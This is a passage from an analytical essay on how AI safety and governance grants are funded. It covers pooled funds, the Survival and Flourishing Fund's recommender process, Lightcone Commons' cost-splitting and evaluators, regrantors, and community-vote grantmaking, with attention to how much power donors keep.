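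Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation, which has its own AI programme, credits the European AI & Society Fund with helping Hewlett work out how Europe fits into its AI grantmaking. Learning from colleagues is sensible, but if many of the fund's partner foundations learn from its staff, their separate decisions will become more alike.

Pools that fund work on catastrophic risk combine even more varied donors. The UK AI Security Institute runs a £27 million fund for alignment research with money from OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government department and several philanthropic funds. The fund received more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the final stage and 60 won grants. A researcher rejected at the first stage lost a chance at all of that money, although the donors may still fund the project separately.

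A pooled fund can also be vulnerable because it depends on a single manager. The AI Safety Fund combined more than $10 million from four AI companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the institute that originally managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. Such a closure could delay grants even if every donor were still able and willing to give.

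### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses several judges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to avoid the problem of majority votes. According to its *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, its funders agree on four to twelve "recommenders" to read applications. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant they want to support, showing how valuable each extra dollar would be. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they trust each one with more money. Software then simulates the resulting grants, and everyone discusses them and revises their curves.

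Suppose a recommender with $300,000 values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 and the next $100,000 at 6, and values the same amounts for group B at 8 and 5. The software allocates each $100,000 where the recommender values it most, first to A, then to B, then to A again. A gets $200,000 and B gets $100,000, and no other recommender has to agree.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that this process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody likes. The study of fishing treaties would have a much better chance of funding under this process than in a pool decided by majority vote.

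The 2025 results suggest that the design works as intended. Twelve recommenders worked in three groups: a Main Track, a Freedom Track concerned with concentrated authority, and a Fairness Track concerned with people who have little power. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations. In 33 of them, only one track put in money, leaving aside a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's views. The AI & Democracy Foundation got all of its $195,000 from the Fairness Track, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance got all of its $400,000 from the Main Track.

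Recommenders in the other tracks had not necessarily rejected these groups, since a recommender may give nothing when somebody else has already covered what a group needs. But at least some of the 33 would probably have received less from a committee that required broad agreement.

Having more recommenders did not give them equal power. The Freedom and Fairness tracks had three recommenders each, and SFF expected each track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but the Freedom Track directed $14 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. A group that appealed only to the Fairness Track's recommenders therefore had much less money available to it. Tallinn, the only funder that year, decided how far to trust each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

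The judges also have little time. One 2026 recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF asked them to spend an hour scoring their interest in 150 to 200 applications, which comes to about 20 seconds each. The company that runs the process replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 applications. A recommender who spent all of the suggested 30 hours on those 50 would have 36 minutes for each.

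The same recommender criticised SFF for its long application form and for taking five months to decide, but thought its grants were moderately good. The recommender also credited the process with not giving staff and advisers large amounts of power. That benefits the donors, but grantees still depend on them for the final decision, as SFF's withdrawn recommendation in October showed.

SFF also encourages its grantees to find other donors. In 2025, about $9.7 million of its $34.3 million was in matching pledges, which it pays only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. This could make a well-connected group more independent, but a group that knows no other donors may never collect the full amount. SFF helps a little by publishing recommendations that Tallinn did not fund, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

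### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who helped develop SFF's process, launched a version in 2026 that any large donor can join. According to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), funders can back projects directly or follow one or more paid evaluators. No funder or evaluator can block a grant that another funder wants to make.

When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one is giving $6 million and the other $3 million, and both want a project to have $300,000, they pay $200,000 and $100,000. If the larger funder thinks the project should get only $150,000, the two split the first $150,000 as $100,000 and $50,000, and the smaller funder can pay the remaining $150,000 alone.

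Under the rule's agreed split, donors gain little by waiting for each other to give first. Lightcone Commons points out that every donor to nonprofits would like to go last, because if others give first, it has more left for the projects that only it cares about. A grantee can run out of money while two willing donors wait for each other.

But splitting costs in proportion to giving also preserves a dominant funder's position. If one funder gave $1 billion and another $50 million, the larger would pay about 95% of the cost of every project they both fully supported, and the grantee would still depend almost entirely on that funder.

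Habryka's early list of funders for the first round totaled about $24 million. Tallinn and Moskovitz were to supply about $15 million of that, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, both run by Caleb Parikh, about $2 million each. Tallinn also finances SFF's main round, so an applicant who tries SFF and then Lightcone Commons gets a new set of evaluations but fewer new donors than the list suggests.

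Funders can also share applications. Lightcone Commons imported recent ones from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so an applicant can reach many donors by answering four basic questions once. This removes much of the application work that keeps small groups dependent on their main funder. But a bad first impression can spread just as easily. Habryka plans to let evaluators in later rounds see past comments about applicants, so a group could lose several chances at funding because of one harsh comment, even after fixing the problem.

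Grantees get some protection once a round is final. Until then, funders can change their minds freely, but afterwards they have two months to pay. Lightcone Commons permanently bars any funder that doesn't pay from the platform and tries to find a replacement.

### The power evaluators gain

Evaluators take over part of the program officer's role. Habryka suggests that a donor who doesn't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading and watching their work, compared with the roughly 50 hours it would take to judge the applications directly. Busy donors will usually prefer the ten hours, so evaluators may decide where most of these donors' money goes.

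Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $2.5 million earns $50,000. The fee pays for work that volunteers might do badly, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what wealthy donors already like. An evaluator who wanted to fund a critic of Tallinn or Moskovitz would have to consider whether that donor would follow the evaluator's advice next time. Anticipatory compliance could then affect evaluators as well as grantees.

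Habryka chooses the evaluators himself, except those whom funders bring. He is also an evaluator and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, for which SFF recommended $1.3 million in 2025. Other evaluators include Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both groups rely on grants. People who run such groups understand the work, but they may also be judging their competitors.

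The same people can also serve in more than one grant process. Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz were both SFF recommenders in 2025, and both signed up for Lightcone's first round. An applicant whom both men dislike would therefore face them again at Lightcone Commons. Soares's institute received $1.6 million from SFF that year, but his own position seems to have mattered little to that grant, because nearly all of it came from the Freedom Track, on which he did not sit.

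According to Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), this puts evaluators in a strange position, since in a task that is supposed to take 30 hours they may direct more money than they will earn in their lives. He worries that people might stop being honest with evaluators who control so much, though he says this has not happened to him at SFF. It may be hard for him to tell, since successful flattery would seem sincere.

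Mowshowitz prefers Lightcone's rule that evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know well. This should improve their judgements, but it leaves an applicant with fewer chances of support. If only one of seven evaluators knows about European labour law, a group working on it depends on that evaluator's judgement.

### Giving regrantors their own budgets

A regrantor can act faster than a committee. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has about 40 regrantors, called "speculators", who share a budget of roughly $20 million, according to a copy of an SFF page, and they approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. If all 40 read an unusual proposal independently and each had only a 5% chance of liking it, the proposal would have an 87% chance of getting some money. In practice, few of them will read any one application, and some will have similar tastes.

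Speculators also control entry to SFF's main process. An applicant needs a grant from one of them to be sure of consideration, and SFF says that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators. SFF then adjusts their budgets based on how later evaluators rate their grants, so speculators who anticipate the evaluators' opinions will gain influence over time. If the evaluators are wrong, this rewards conformity rather than good judgement.

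Individual regrantors can still make grants that an institution would not. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what remained in his Manifund budget, although he had intended the money for researchers who study scheming by AI systems. By then, Good Ventures had stopped funding most of Lightcone's work. The grant was much smaller than the funding Lightcone had lost, and regranting budgets are rarely large enough to replace a main funder. They are more useful to a newcomer who needs $25,000 to produce a first report to show to someone else.

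### Giving affected communities a vote

A community vote brings in people who differ more from foundation staff than new experts would. People who have lost benefits because of faulty software may notice a problem that no program officer has considered. A vote also gives communities more power than the late consultation that Lin, Kawakami and colleagues found in funders' calls, because a clinic's patients, for example, could choose to spend the money on buses instead of software.

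Humanity AI's open call has a similar aim but shares a different kind of decision. It defines "community-led" projects as those in which the people most affected set the goals and lead the work. This gives those people control over a project after it wins a grant, but no vote on which projects win.

There appears to be no published evaluation of participatory grantmaking in AI governance, and very little evidence from technology funding more broadly. A useful evaluation would give the same applications to a community panel and to foundation staff, fund some that only the panel chose, and compare the results. A panel would probably choose different projects, but without such a test nobody knows whether they would be better.

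Letting a panel vote on grants can also leave most of a foundation's power intact. If a foundation with $100 million to give lets a panel of tenants allocate $1 million, its staff still control 99% of the money. The foundation decides who sits on the panel and whether to hold another round, so panel members who want one may hesitate to fund the foundation's critics.
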